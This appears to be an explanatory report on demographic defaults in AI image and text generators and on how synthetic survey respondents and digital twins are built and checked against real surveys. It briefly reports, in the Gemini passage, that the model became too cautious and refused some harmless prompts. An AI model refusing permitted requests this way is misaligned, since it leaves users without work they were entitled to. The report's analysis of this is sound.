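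An average can hide an unrealistic spread of ages. The people GPT Image generated had an average age of about 32, close to the world's median of about 31. But Balestri found that both generators produced few children or old people, while about a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and a tenth is 65 or over.

In other cases, the result depends on which standard is chosen. If 90% of a country's nurses are women, a generator that draws 90% of nurses as women matches the workforce but repeats an imbalance that a careers website may want to avoid. An even split would suit the website better but would mislead someone illustrating a report on who works in hospitals. The user's country seems a sensible standard for everyday pictures, but applying it requires knowing the country, which systems often infer from language.

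What counts as an even split also depends on how the tester divides people up. Mor-Lan and colleagues give equal weight to every country that shares a language. By that standard, models over-represent Mexico and under-represent Honduras. But Mexico has more than ten times as many people, so a Spanish speaker with no stated location is much more likely to be Mexican than Honduran. The researchers scored each country by dividing its share of the models' answers by its share of the dataset, so 1 means equal treatment. A country with ten times the population scored only about 0.19 higher. Relative to population, the models probably favour large countries too little.

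OpenAI publicly chose a standard in July 2022. It announced that when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as with "firefighter", its image generator DALL-E 2 would generate people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. Google tried something similar with Gemini, and the result shows what happens when a system applies one standard to every request.

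In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War and the US founding fathers as people of various ethnicities. Google paused the generation of images of people on February 22, three weeks after introducing it. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. He still defended showing a range for requests such as someone walking a dog, because he thought users around the world would not want to see only one ethnicity.

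Google restored the feature for paying subscribers in August 2024, with a new image model. Outsiders cannot see what either company now does when a prompt leaves a person's gender or ethnicity unspecified, but the January 2026 images suggest that the companies do little to vary ethnicity, at least when software developers use the generators directly. Balestri suggests that Gemini's figure of 94% women may be an over-correction of an earlier male default. That is speculation, and a correction aimed at both gender and ethnicity would be hard to reconcile with the figure of 96% white. After its earlier problem of showing a range of people where none was wanted, Gemini now seems to show almost no range in the cases where Raghavan had said one was wanted.

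### Asking, stating the assumption or giving several answers

A system that lacks a detail can ask the user, state what it has assumed or give several answers instead of guessing silently. Wang and Suresh recommend asking about location when the rules differ by country, and otherwise stating the scope at the start or briefly covering several countries. They have not tested these options on users.

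Asking the user has the best evidence behind it, because the models that Okite and colleagues tested were almost always right once they were given the user's country. But it adds a step, which is a minor inconvenience for tax advice and a serious problem for somebody who needs an emergency number. Newcomers to a country may also not know which detail matters, such as whether the rules depend on citizenship or residence.

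A model can state its assumption in a few words. In Żatuchin's test, ChatGPT began one of its Turkish replies from Berlin with "if you work as a freelancer in Germany", so a user who had moved or was travelling could correct it. Stating the assumption helps only if the rest of the reply follows from it. Two of the English replies mentioned Estonia but then left out Estonian suppliers.

Giving several answers works well when each is short, as with emergency numbers, or when variety is the goal, as with four pictures of someone walking a dog. Several long answers about employment law soon become unreadable. Somebody also has to choose which answers to include. The tuned models tend to add the United States, which shows that this choice can reintroduce a default.

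As another solution, companies increasingly offer assistants that remember earlier conversations and work out the missing detail from them. When Okite and colleagues gave the four models a past conversation that hinted at the user's country, 73% to 95% of answers suited that country. Finding the right conversation is harder. Across all the study's questions, which also covered topics such as age and health, Qwen 3.5 27B was 74% accurate when given only the relevant conversations. Its accuracy fell to 47.5% when they were among 200, barely better than the 46% it achieved with no history. Memory can also preserve wrong guesses. In a small trial with two invented users, Sun and colleagues found that the five models that accumulated inferences most quickly went on to remove no more than 5% of them.

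## How synthetic respondents are built

Builders of synthetic respondents specify a person for the model to answer survey questions as. If nobody specifies one, the model falls back on its default human. The builders first define a target population and obtain profiles of people in it. They then turn each profile into a prompt, ask the question, convert the reply into data and weight the result.

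### From a population to a dataset

Kim and Cho (2026) followed these steps in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* to test whether a synthetic panel could reproduce a national survey of media use in South Korea. Their profiles came from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's public dataset of a million invented Koreans. Software had drawn each record's age, sex, province and similar details to match official statistics, and a language model had written descriptions of the person's background and hobbies. Kim and Cho sorted the records into 14 groups by sex and age and drew 200 to 600 at random from each, about 8,000 in all.

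Each prompt contained one record and an instruction to answer consistently as that person. An invented prompt for the pharmacy example might read:

> You are a 71-year-old retired bus driver in rural Ohio. You live alone and take two medicines a day. Answer as this person would. How likely are you to sign up for text message reminders from your pharmacy? 1 = very unlikely, 2 = unlikely, 3 = unsure, 4 = likely, 5 = very likely. Reply with the number only.

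The model might reply "2", which researchers add to the dataset as they would a person's answer. Kim and Cho had each persona answer the whole questionnaire at once and repeated the request up to three times if an answer was missing or out of range. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, instead read the probability of each option number, which shows how likely the model was to answer "3". They could do this only with open models. The commercial GPT-6.1-Sol did not provide probabilities, so they used a single answer per persona.

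Weighting then adjusts how much each persona counts, so that the panel matches the make-up of the target population. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. This design suits comparisons between countries, but an unweighted average would count the smallest country as much as the largest and so would not describe Europeans as a whole.

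Builders make many smaller choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines whether four of them, including the choice of model and the amount of demographic detail, can change how well a silicon sample matches human data.

### Who gets into the panel

The profiles can skew a result before the model answers anything. For a yes/no question and a panel with G groups,

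synthetic estimate = w₁m₁ + … + w_G m_G

where w is a group's share of the panel and m is the share of its synthetic members who answer yes. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling as a way to separate the two. Internet users are not a cross-section of voters, so a model that invents its own respondents is likely to get the group shares wrong. Argyle and colleagues therefore took their profiles from nationally representative surveys and used the model only for the answers.

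Suppose that 30% of patients are under 35, and that 80% of them want text reminders, compared with 30% of older patients. Overall, 45% of patients want reminders. If a model writes the patient profiles and makes 90% of them under 35, the result rises to 75%, even if the model answers perfectly for both age groups. Such a panel is plausible, since the people models invented for Amidei and colleagues had an average age of only about 30.

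Anthology, a method that Bang and colleagues used for comparison, lets a model write life stories freely. Researchers then infer each narrator's demographics and match the stories to real survey respondents. The matching corrects the demographic proportions only if the model has written enough stories that fit the people it would normally leave out.

Profiles drawn from official statistics avoid most of this problem, but "matches the census" is a vague claim. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) checked the million Korean records against several official counts. They divided adults into 204 groups by sex, age band and province and calculated the total variation distance, which is the largest error in the share of any group or combination of groups.

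The records differed from the April 2026 resident register by up to 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error for a survey of 2,900 people. They differed from the 2024 census of Korean nationals by only 0.56 points, about the margin of error for a survey of 30,000. Unlike the census count, the register includes Koreans living abroad. The population also changed. The register shifted by 1.60 points between January 2025 and April 2026 as the share of people aged 70 and over grew, so a panel can become less representative even if its records stay the same.

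Reweighting repairs this kind of error well. People aged 70 and over made up 15.17% of the records and 16.30% of the April 2026 register, so each of their answers should count about 1.07 times (16.30/15.17). Applying this calculation to all 204 groups removes the gap. Raking, a method that needs only the totals for each variable, adjusts the weights to match the population by sex, then age, then province, repeating until all three match. It reduced the maximum error from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Some error remained because correct totals for age and province do not guarantee the right number of old people in each province.

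But weighting cannot add people who are missing from the data. The Korean records start at age 19, so weighting them cannot produce any 18-year-old voters. In Kim and Cho's comparison, the youngest group covered ages 10 to 19, but all of its synthetic respondents were 19.

Weighting also does not change the answers. If synthetic 75-year-olds answer like 40-year-olds, counting them more heavily only gives the wrong answers more influence. Correcting the answers requires human answers to compare them with.

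### Profiles made of demographic details

Demographic profiles are the easiest to obtain, because censuses and existing surveys already contain the information. Whether these profiles are enough depends on the model's algorithmic fidelity, which Argyle and colleagues define as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. The researchers assume that a model contains many patterns of answers and that the right prompt can select a particular group's pattern.

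"Out of One, Many" proposes four criteria for judging whether a language model can stand in for human respondents. Readers should not be able to tell the model's answers from people's, and they should be able to guess the respondent's background from the answers. The answers should also follow naturally from the profile, and the links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. The paper sets no pass mark, and researchers have to check each topic and group separately.

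In their best-known test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 profiles of participants in the American National Election Studies, including their race, age, church attendance, party and ideology. They recorded which candidate the model was more likely to name when completing "In 2016, I voted for", and did the same for 2012 and 2020. The model's answers correlated with people's reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94.

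The model matched the votes of 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. Choosing the Democrat every time would have matched 60%, 52% and 59%. The model clearly used the profiles, but these included party and ideology, which strongly predict an American's vote. It matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents who leaned towards neither party.

### Twins made from interviews and questionnaires

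A digital twin needs much more human data, because each person has to answer questions at length. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and views. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and had a model answer the General Social Survey as that person. Participants also answered the survey themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

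The project's widely quoted 85% figure is a relative accuracy, the share of answers that the twin matched divided by the share that the person repeated. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that demographic details alone gave about 70% on this scale in the original 2024 results. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. People gave the same answer again 79.5% of the time. The table compares the new results with this 79.5% rate and with a baseline that always predicts the sample's most common answer. The last column shows how far each method gets from that baseline (0%) to people's own consistency (100%).

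| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Progress from baseline to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

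Every method looks good on relative accuracy because even the baseline scores 75%, so the last column is better for comparing them. Demographic details barely helped the model predict how one person differed from another, while an interview or a set of survey answers brought it halfway to predicting those differences perfectly.

The interview does not have to be long. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the model could infer the answer from them for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews did not help with games played for real money, where no twin predicted people's choices better than the sample average.

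Three of the researchers are co-founders of Simile, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, and the participants consented to academic use only. The scores therefore support the method but do not measure the twins Simile sells.

Questionnaires can replace the interview. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four sessions, covering personality, reasoning, finances and classic experiments on decision-making. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the resulting prompts were about 128,000 characters long. The digital twins built from these prompts then answered 88 questions that the researchers had held back.

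The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, and people who answered the same questions again scored 81.7%, which gives a relative accuracy of about 88%. This figure is not comparable with Park and colleagues' 87%, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 5, a twin that answers 4 when the person answered 2 is off by half the range and scores 0.5. Random guessing therefore scored 59.2%, or 72% in relative terms. The dozen or so variations the researchers tried, including other models, shorter summaries and fine-tuning, all scored between 68% and 72%.

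A model given a person's answers to a long questionnaire, known as a digital twin, can still answer as itself instead of as that person. About 45% of the human participants refused a vaccine that had a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu that killed 10% of those infected, compared with 4% of the twins. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the right number.

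Collecting such data is expensive. Park and colleagues paid $60 per person for the interview and first round of surveys, or about $63,000 in total, and Toubia and colleagues paid $37 per person, or about $76,000 in total. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a cheaper method that builds twins from existing survey records on jobs, families and households.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, also used an existing survey, a Taiwanese election study. They gave models five demographic details and a person's answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers, and asked them to predict the person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method, reached 58.3% with the same personal information,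 but it had also learned from about 960 other people's answers to those 14 questions. A language model is most useful when nobody has asked the question yet, since a conventional method may do better once enough people have answered it.

### Training on other people's answers

Fine-tuning puts human data into the model itself instead of the prompt. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, released SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered one of them. They trained four open models on the part that came from Pew polls. This requires no individual's answers, only the percentages for each group. If h is the human share for an option and s is the model's probability, the training minimises

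penalty = h₁ ln(h₁/s₁) + … + h_K ln(h_K/s_K)

If people split 60/40 on a question, a model that answers 70/30 gets a penalty of 0.02, while one that answers 95/5 gets 0.56. Training with this penalty therefore discourages the near-unanimous answers that post-training often produces.

The headline result is that training reduced the gap between models and people by "up to 46%". In the detailed results for OpinionQA questions, which were not in the training data, the Wasserstein distance was 32% to 40% lower than with the best prompt. For the smallest Llama model, it fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Sampling error alone would leave a distance of about 0.031, so training closed about 47% of the gap it could have closed. Groups missing from the training data improved almost as much as those in it.

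General models may be making some of this specialised training unnecessary. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. Its average error on new questions, measured as total variation distance, was 0.047, compared with 0.033 for Claude Opus 5.5 with only a few examples in the prompt.

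Centaur was trained on experiments instead of surveys. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, keeping 10% of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), compared with 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

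Centaur made these predictions from the same person's earlier choices in the experiment, which a survey panel would not have. In three further tests it worked from its own earlier choices instead, and its behaviour still resembled people's. But these were learning and decision tasks, so the results do not show that Centaur can predict opinions about a pharmacy.

### Turning free text into ratings

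The toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs developed a different way to turn the model's reply into data, called semantic similarity rating. The model answers in free text. The bus driver might say, "I'd maybe try it, but I keep my pills by the kettle so I don't forget." Software compares the meaning of the reply with a reference statement for each point on the scale, such as "I'm not sure whether I would sign up" for 3. It then spreads the answer across the scale according to the similarities, for instance 25% on 2, 50% on 3 and 25% on 4. The method works with ordinary demographic profiles, so it needs little human data except to check the results.

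Maier and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested the method on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. Suchecki and Florès summarise the result as about 90% of human test–retest reliability. The researchers calculated this figure by dividing the correlation between synthetic and human ratings of the products by the correlation expected if people rated the products again. The expected correlation was only about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.72 between synthetic and human ratings counts as 90%. The score measures how well the method ranks products, not how well it predicts individuals, and it would not change if every synthetic rating were a full point too high.

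The free-text step mainly improved the spread of answers. When GPT-4o rated products directly from their descriptions, it already scored almost 90% for ranking, but its ratings were bunched together. Their distribution scored only about 0.36 for similarity to the human one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with above 0.85 for semantic similarity rating. A company that only wants to know which of several products people like best may therefore gain little from the extra step, but one that wants to know how many people dislike a product needs the more realistic spread.

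## Checking synthetic respondents against real surveys

Researchers check whether a synthetic panel resembles a population by asking real members of that population the same questions and comparing the answers. They can make this comparison in at least seven ways, and a panel that does well on one test may do badly on another.

| Test | What the tester compares |
|---|---|
| Topline error | Percentages for the whole population |
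| Spread of answers | How much respondents differ from one another |
| Subgroup error | Percentages within parts of the population, such as an age group or a party's voters |
| Individual agreement | Each synthetic respondent's answers with those of its human counterpart |
| Relations between variables | How answers go together, for example income and trust in pharmacies |
| Experimental effects | How far answers shift when respondents see a different message |
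| New questions | Any of these, on subjects too recent for the model's training data |

### Why an accurate topline is not enough

Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 70% of one and 30% of the other support a policy. Overall support is 50%. A model that estimates 90% and 10% gets the overall figure right, but it is off by 20 points for each group and doubles the gap between them from 40 points to 80.

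You couldn't detect the mistake from the overall spread of answers. The total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. In this example, that is 0.21 + 0.04 for the people and 0.09 + 0.16 for the model, so both total 0.25. The synthetic members of each group agree with one another too much, the groups are too far apart, and the two errors cancel. On a yes/no question, they always cancel when the model gets the overall percentage who say yes right, because that percentage determines the total variance.

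The wrong mix of people in a synthetic panel can also hide wrong answers. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review of this research, give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 30% and 70% of people say yes. A synthetic panel draws 70% of its members from the first group, and 40% of the first group's members and 80% of the second's say yes. The panel's overall estimate is 52%, only 2 points too high. If a researcher then weights the two groups equally, the estimate rises to 60%. Each group's answers were 10 points too high, but the panel had too many people from the group less likely to say yes, which offset most of the error.

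### How large the topline errors are

The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a probability-based panel of American adults, provides good human answers to compare with synthetic ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) built digital twins from this panel and tested them on three recent questionnaires. Hou and Wang report an average error of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. The twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults, and the results varied with the AI model.

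For comparison, a random sample of 1,000 people would miss a true figure of 50% by about 1.3 points on average, and a random sample of 11 would miss it by about 12.

The survey firm Verasight has published a series of tests of synthetic respondents since 2025. It sells human survey samples, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. But it has published the prompt and question wording for its most ambitious test, so others can check whether it tested the method fairly. Pew isn't neutral either, since it conducts polls and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion.

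Its first study gave GPT-4o mini the demographic details and party of 1,500 real respondents. The model's estimate of Donald Trump's approval was off by about four points, but on a question about local zoning rules, the model put the wrong side ahead and almost never answered "don't know". A later study used GPT-5.2 and 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points, not counting questions that allowed several answers, which the researchers left out of the main analysis because the model did so badly on them.

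In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) then tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, which they named THESEUS. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models, trained on about 15,000 survey respondents, to give each one a likely party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each of these simulated people, or agents, was to choose each answer. They call the agents digital twins, but unlike Pew's twins, the agents were not each built from one person's own survey answers.

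| Test | Questions | Average topline error |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, first study | Trump approval | About 4 points |
| Verasight, GPT-5.2 | 52, mostly non-political | 14.5 points |
| Verasight, THESEUS | 16, political | 6.6 points |
| Pew | Nearly 300, from three questionnaires | About 12 points |

These figures depend heavily on which questions the testers asked. THESEUS was off by only 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and by 2.1 on Trump approval. Those errors are close to the error of a real poll, which Morris and colleagues estimated by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from their own survey data. But THESEUS was off by 9.2 points on deporting all undocumented immigrants and by 11 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending.

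Party, ideology and past vote largely determine whether an American approves of Trump, and pollsters have published thousands of approval results for models to learn from. Most questions that a company would pay to have answered depend less on those traits and have fewer published results. Synthetic panels are therefore most accurate on questions that recent polls have already covered.

In a 2026 study by Yutong Li and colleagues that Hou and Wang review, models predicted the overall results of several Pew surveys better than three simple baselines: an even split across the options, a bell-shaped spread and the average of past results. Beating the average of past results is the most impressive, since a researcher could easily use that average without a model. But the models still got the differences between the parties wrong. In another study in the review, by Jiang and colleagues, adding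 a language model to past human data helped much more on some questions than on others.

### More synthetic respondents do not help

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A bigger sample, which an analyst might request after seeing a large error in an ordinary poll, brings the result closer to the model's average answer, which is itself wrong.

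Adding more synthetic respondents also makes the margin of error more misleading. Hou and Wang calculate the effect when 45% of people would say yes but each synthetic respondent has a 50% chance of doing so. With 100 synthetic respondents, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time. With 1,000, it does so only 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around 50% instead of 45%.

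Changing the prompts and models helped less than Morris and colleagues had hoped. Asking the model to reason through each agent's profile before answering reduced the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, and GPT-5.4 did about as well overall as its smaller version, though each was better on different questions. An earlier report by Morris, Leff and Enns, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Predictions of the congressional vote improved, but those of Trump approval got worse.

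Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of THESEUS's error to the statistical models that assigned the political attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This split assumes the two errors add together. But they can cancel, as the example with the wrong mix of people shows, so the language model's share could be larger than 3.0 points.

### Groups pushed apart and groups pulled together

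Errors are usually larger for subgroups than for the whole population. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the company's first study had an overall error within four points, but subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. THESEUS was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Small samples cannot explain this, since the researchers could create any number of synthetic Democrats.

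Pew's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that synthetic respondents in its test exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Verasight found the opposite in THESEUS, where synthetic Republicans were not far enough to the right and synthetic Democrats were not far enough to the left.

The way Verasight created its agents probably explains much of this. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each based on demographics and location. In a group of people with the same demographic details, half Republican and half Democratic, nearly all the Republicans vote Republican. If software draws party and vote separately, half of the Republican agents will have voted for the Democrat. Verasight's published sample profile shows a milder mismatch, an independent who is "very liberal"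 and did not vote. A language model given such contradictory profiles will reasonably place the agents nearer the middle.

This would also explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. THESEUS did not have the same problem with Black voters, young people or college graduates, all groups that lean Democratic. Race, age and education came from real census records, and the statistical models predicted attitudes from them, which preserved the link between those traits and politics. Pew's twins started from real panel members, so each twin's party and other characteristics already belonged to the same person.

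The form of the answer also matters. THESEUS averaged probabilities, which preserves less likely answers, whereas agents that each give only their most likely answer can make a group look unanimous. THESEUS's prompt also told the model to expect 18% to 35% "don't know" answers on unfamiliar policies, which reduces how much Republicans' and Democrats' answers can differ.

Whether a synthetic panel exaggerates or shrinks the gap between groups depends on how the builder made it. A buyer therefore has to check each panel and can't apply the same correction to all of them.

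### Whether a twin matches its own person

The largest public test of digital twins of individual people is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Its participants came from Twin-2K-500, for which they had each already answered more than 500 questions, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or likelihood of applying for a job. The researchers compared each person's answers with those of their digital twin and with those of the same language model given less information.

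| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, as in the original Twin-2K-500 study. The full twins did not differ significantly in accuracy from a model given only 14 demographic details. They did better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people.

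The twins' averages were not much more accurate. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers calculate is about the error expected from a survey of ten people.

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five types. Twins are too similar to one another, rely on stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, and show ideological bias in their answers. They are also "hyper-rational". For example, nearly all the Twin-2K-500 twins knew how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

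These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose best twins closed two thirds of the gap between a simple baseline and people's own consistency. But the tests differed in several ways. Park and colleagues used established survey questions, some of which participants had effectively answered in their interviews, while Peng and colleagues included new and unpublished studies. The newer results also come from Claude Opus 5.5, which did not exist in 2025.

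The two projects also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. A model can score well across questions without any information about the individual, for example by predicting that everyone trusts nurses more than car dealers. A company that wants to predict which customers will leave needs the correlation across people.

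A synthetic panel can also be useful for studying groups even if it matches individuals poorly. In 2026, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared synthetic answers with the Eurobarometer, a survey of public opinion in the European Union. According to Hou and Wang's summary, some models reproduced overall and subgroup patterns despite limited agreement with individual respondents.

### How answers go together

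Researchers often care less about percentages than about relationships, such as whether trust in a pharmacy goes with taking medicine on time. A synthetic panel can get every percentage right and still miss the relationship. Suppose half of all patients trust their pharmacy, and those same patients are the ones who take their medicine on time. If a model gets both percentages right but answers the two questions independently, only half of the synthetic patients who trust their pharmacy will take their medicine on time. A manager using this data would conclude that trust makes no difference.

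Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, compared ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's answers with those of real respondents to the American National Election Studies. They gave the model the respondents' profiles and asked how warmly it felt towards various social and political groups. Its average ratings were fairly close to the human ones, but its individual ratings varied less. The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic was related to an answer when the others stayed the same, and 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so a validation may not hold after a provider updates its model.

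That model is long obsolete, but newer work has found similar problems. In 2026, Yueqi Xie and colleagues compared synthetic data with seven human datasets, some of which follow the same people over time. Hou and Wang report that almost no synthetic data passed tests of the order in which life events happen. With large samples, such tests can reject data over even a small difference, so a near-zero pass rate does not show how far the synthetic sequences were from the real ones.

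Two other 2026 studies in the review looked outside the United States. In Chinese survey data, Mingkun Cui and Xiong found that models distorted some of the links between people's attitudes and their income, sex, or urban residence. Fadong Chen and colleagues compared models with people in 74 countries on economic preferences. The models matched the human data on 77.8% of the relationships between preferences and demographic traits, but on only 48.1% of those between preferences and cultural dimensions. Synthetic panels may therefore reproduce differences between men and women better than differences between societies.

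### Predicting the results of experiments

Models have done best at predicting how people respond to a change. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. In a typical survey experiment, some people read one message, others read a different one or none, and researchers compare their answers. The team had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers under each condition, then calculated the difference between conditions.

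The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found that the model did as well as human forecasters or better. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that memorization does not explain this accuracy, because the correlation was similarly high for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

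A model with topline errors of 12 points can still estimate an experiment's effect accurately, because comparing the two conditions removes any error that is the same in both. If a message raises support among people from 40% to 46%, and the model gives 55% and 61%, both of its percentages are 15 points too high, but its estimate of the 6-point effect is exact. A model can also reproduce a population's usual answers and still misjudge how a message would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes that argument in its title.

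The predictions are more reliable for ranking messages than for estimating how well each will work. In the American experiments, real effects rose by only 0.56 points for each extra point that GPT-4 predicted. If it predicted that one message would beat another by 10 points, the real difference would be closer to 5.6 points on average.

However, GPT-4 exaggerated some effects but not others. When Hou and Wang reanalysed 1,678 comparisons from these experiments, the predicted effect was larger than the observed one 52.9% of the time, which is not clearly different from half. In a separate collection of psychology and management experiments based on imagined scenarios, it was larger 68.4% of the time. Halving every prediction would therefore make some of them less accurate.

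Accuracy also depends on the type of experiment. The correlation fell to 0.39 in a secondary set of megastudies, which test many interventions at once. It was also low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and for differences in how demographic groups react to the same message. A health service could use GPT-4 to shortlist reminder messages, but on these results it has little reason to trust a prediction that one message will work better for older patients.

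More complicated effects are also harder to reproduce. In 2025, Ziyan Cui and colleagues had three models repeat scenario experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, where one factor changes the answer, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Detailed profiles don't guarantee success, since the twins in the original Twin-2K-500 study reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

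### Questions newer than the training data

A test on old surveys can't show whether a model is predicting answers or remembering them, because it may have read the results. Two of Verasight's tests avoid this. THESEUS included a question about how much people had heard of the American strikes in Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model's training. The synthetic answers were off by 12.8 points, the worst result in THESEUS. But they were also off by 10.1 points on whether people would consider a candidate from a new party, which doesn't depend on recent events, so a lack of recent information is only part of the problem.

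When Morris and colleagues gave the agents a news briefing, results got worse on most questions, because the agents responded to the briefing as if it were an instruction and all moved towards the national picture it described. Asking the model for a national estimate and moving every agent's answers partway towards it worked better, particularly for recent events. The results then depend partly on a forecast for the whole population that doesn't use the agents.

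Elections provide a stricter test, because the answer does not come from another survey. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same researchers predicted 14 competitive races five weeks before election day. They created 1,000 personas per state, adjusted them to match the 2024 election result and Pew's figures for party identification, and had GPT-6-sol estimate how each would vote. They then compared both the predictions and the polling averages from the same day with preliminary results.

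| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. An error in the margin is twice the error in one party's vote share, so the synthetic forecast was off by about 4.2 points on each party's share and the polls by about 3.2.

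The polls were only slightly more accurate. Both methods underestimated the Democrats nearly everywhere, and most of the difference between their errors comes from that shared bias. Without it, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points. Fourteen races in a single year are also too few to establish a small difference, and calling one more winner correctly means very little. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls in general also understated the Democrats' advantage, though they had the direction of the election right.

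Elections are also an easy case for synthetic respondents, as Verasight acknowledges. Voting depends heavily on party, and the researchers had recent human data to help them adjust their personas. The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are harder to predict from party. Differences between groups were mostly in the right direction but too small, as were the differences between parties in THESEUS.

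### Comparison with opt-in panels

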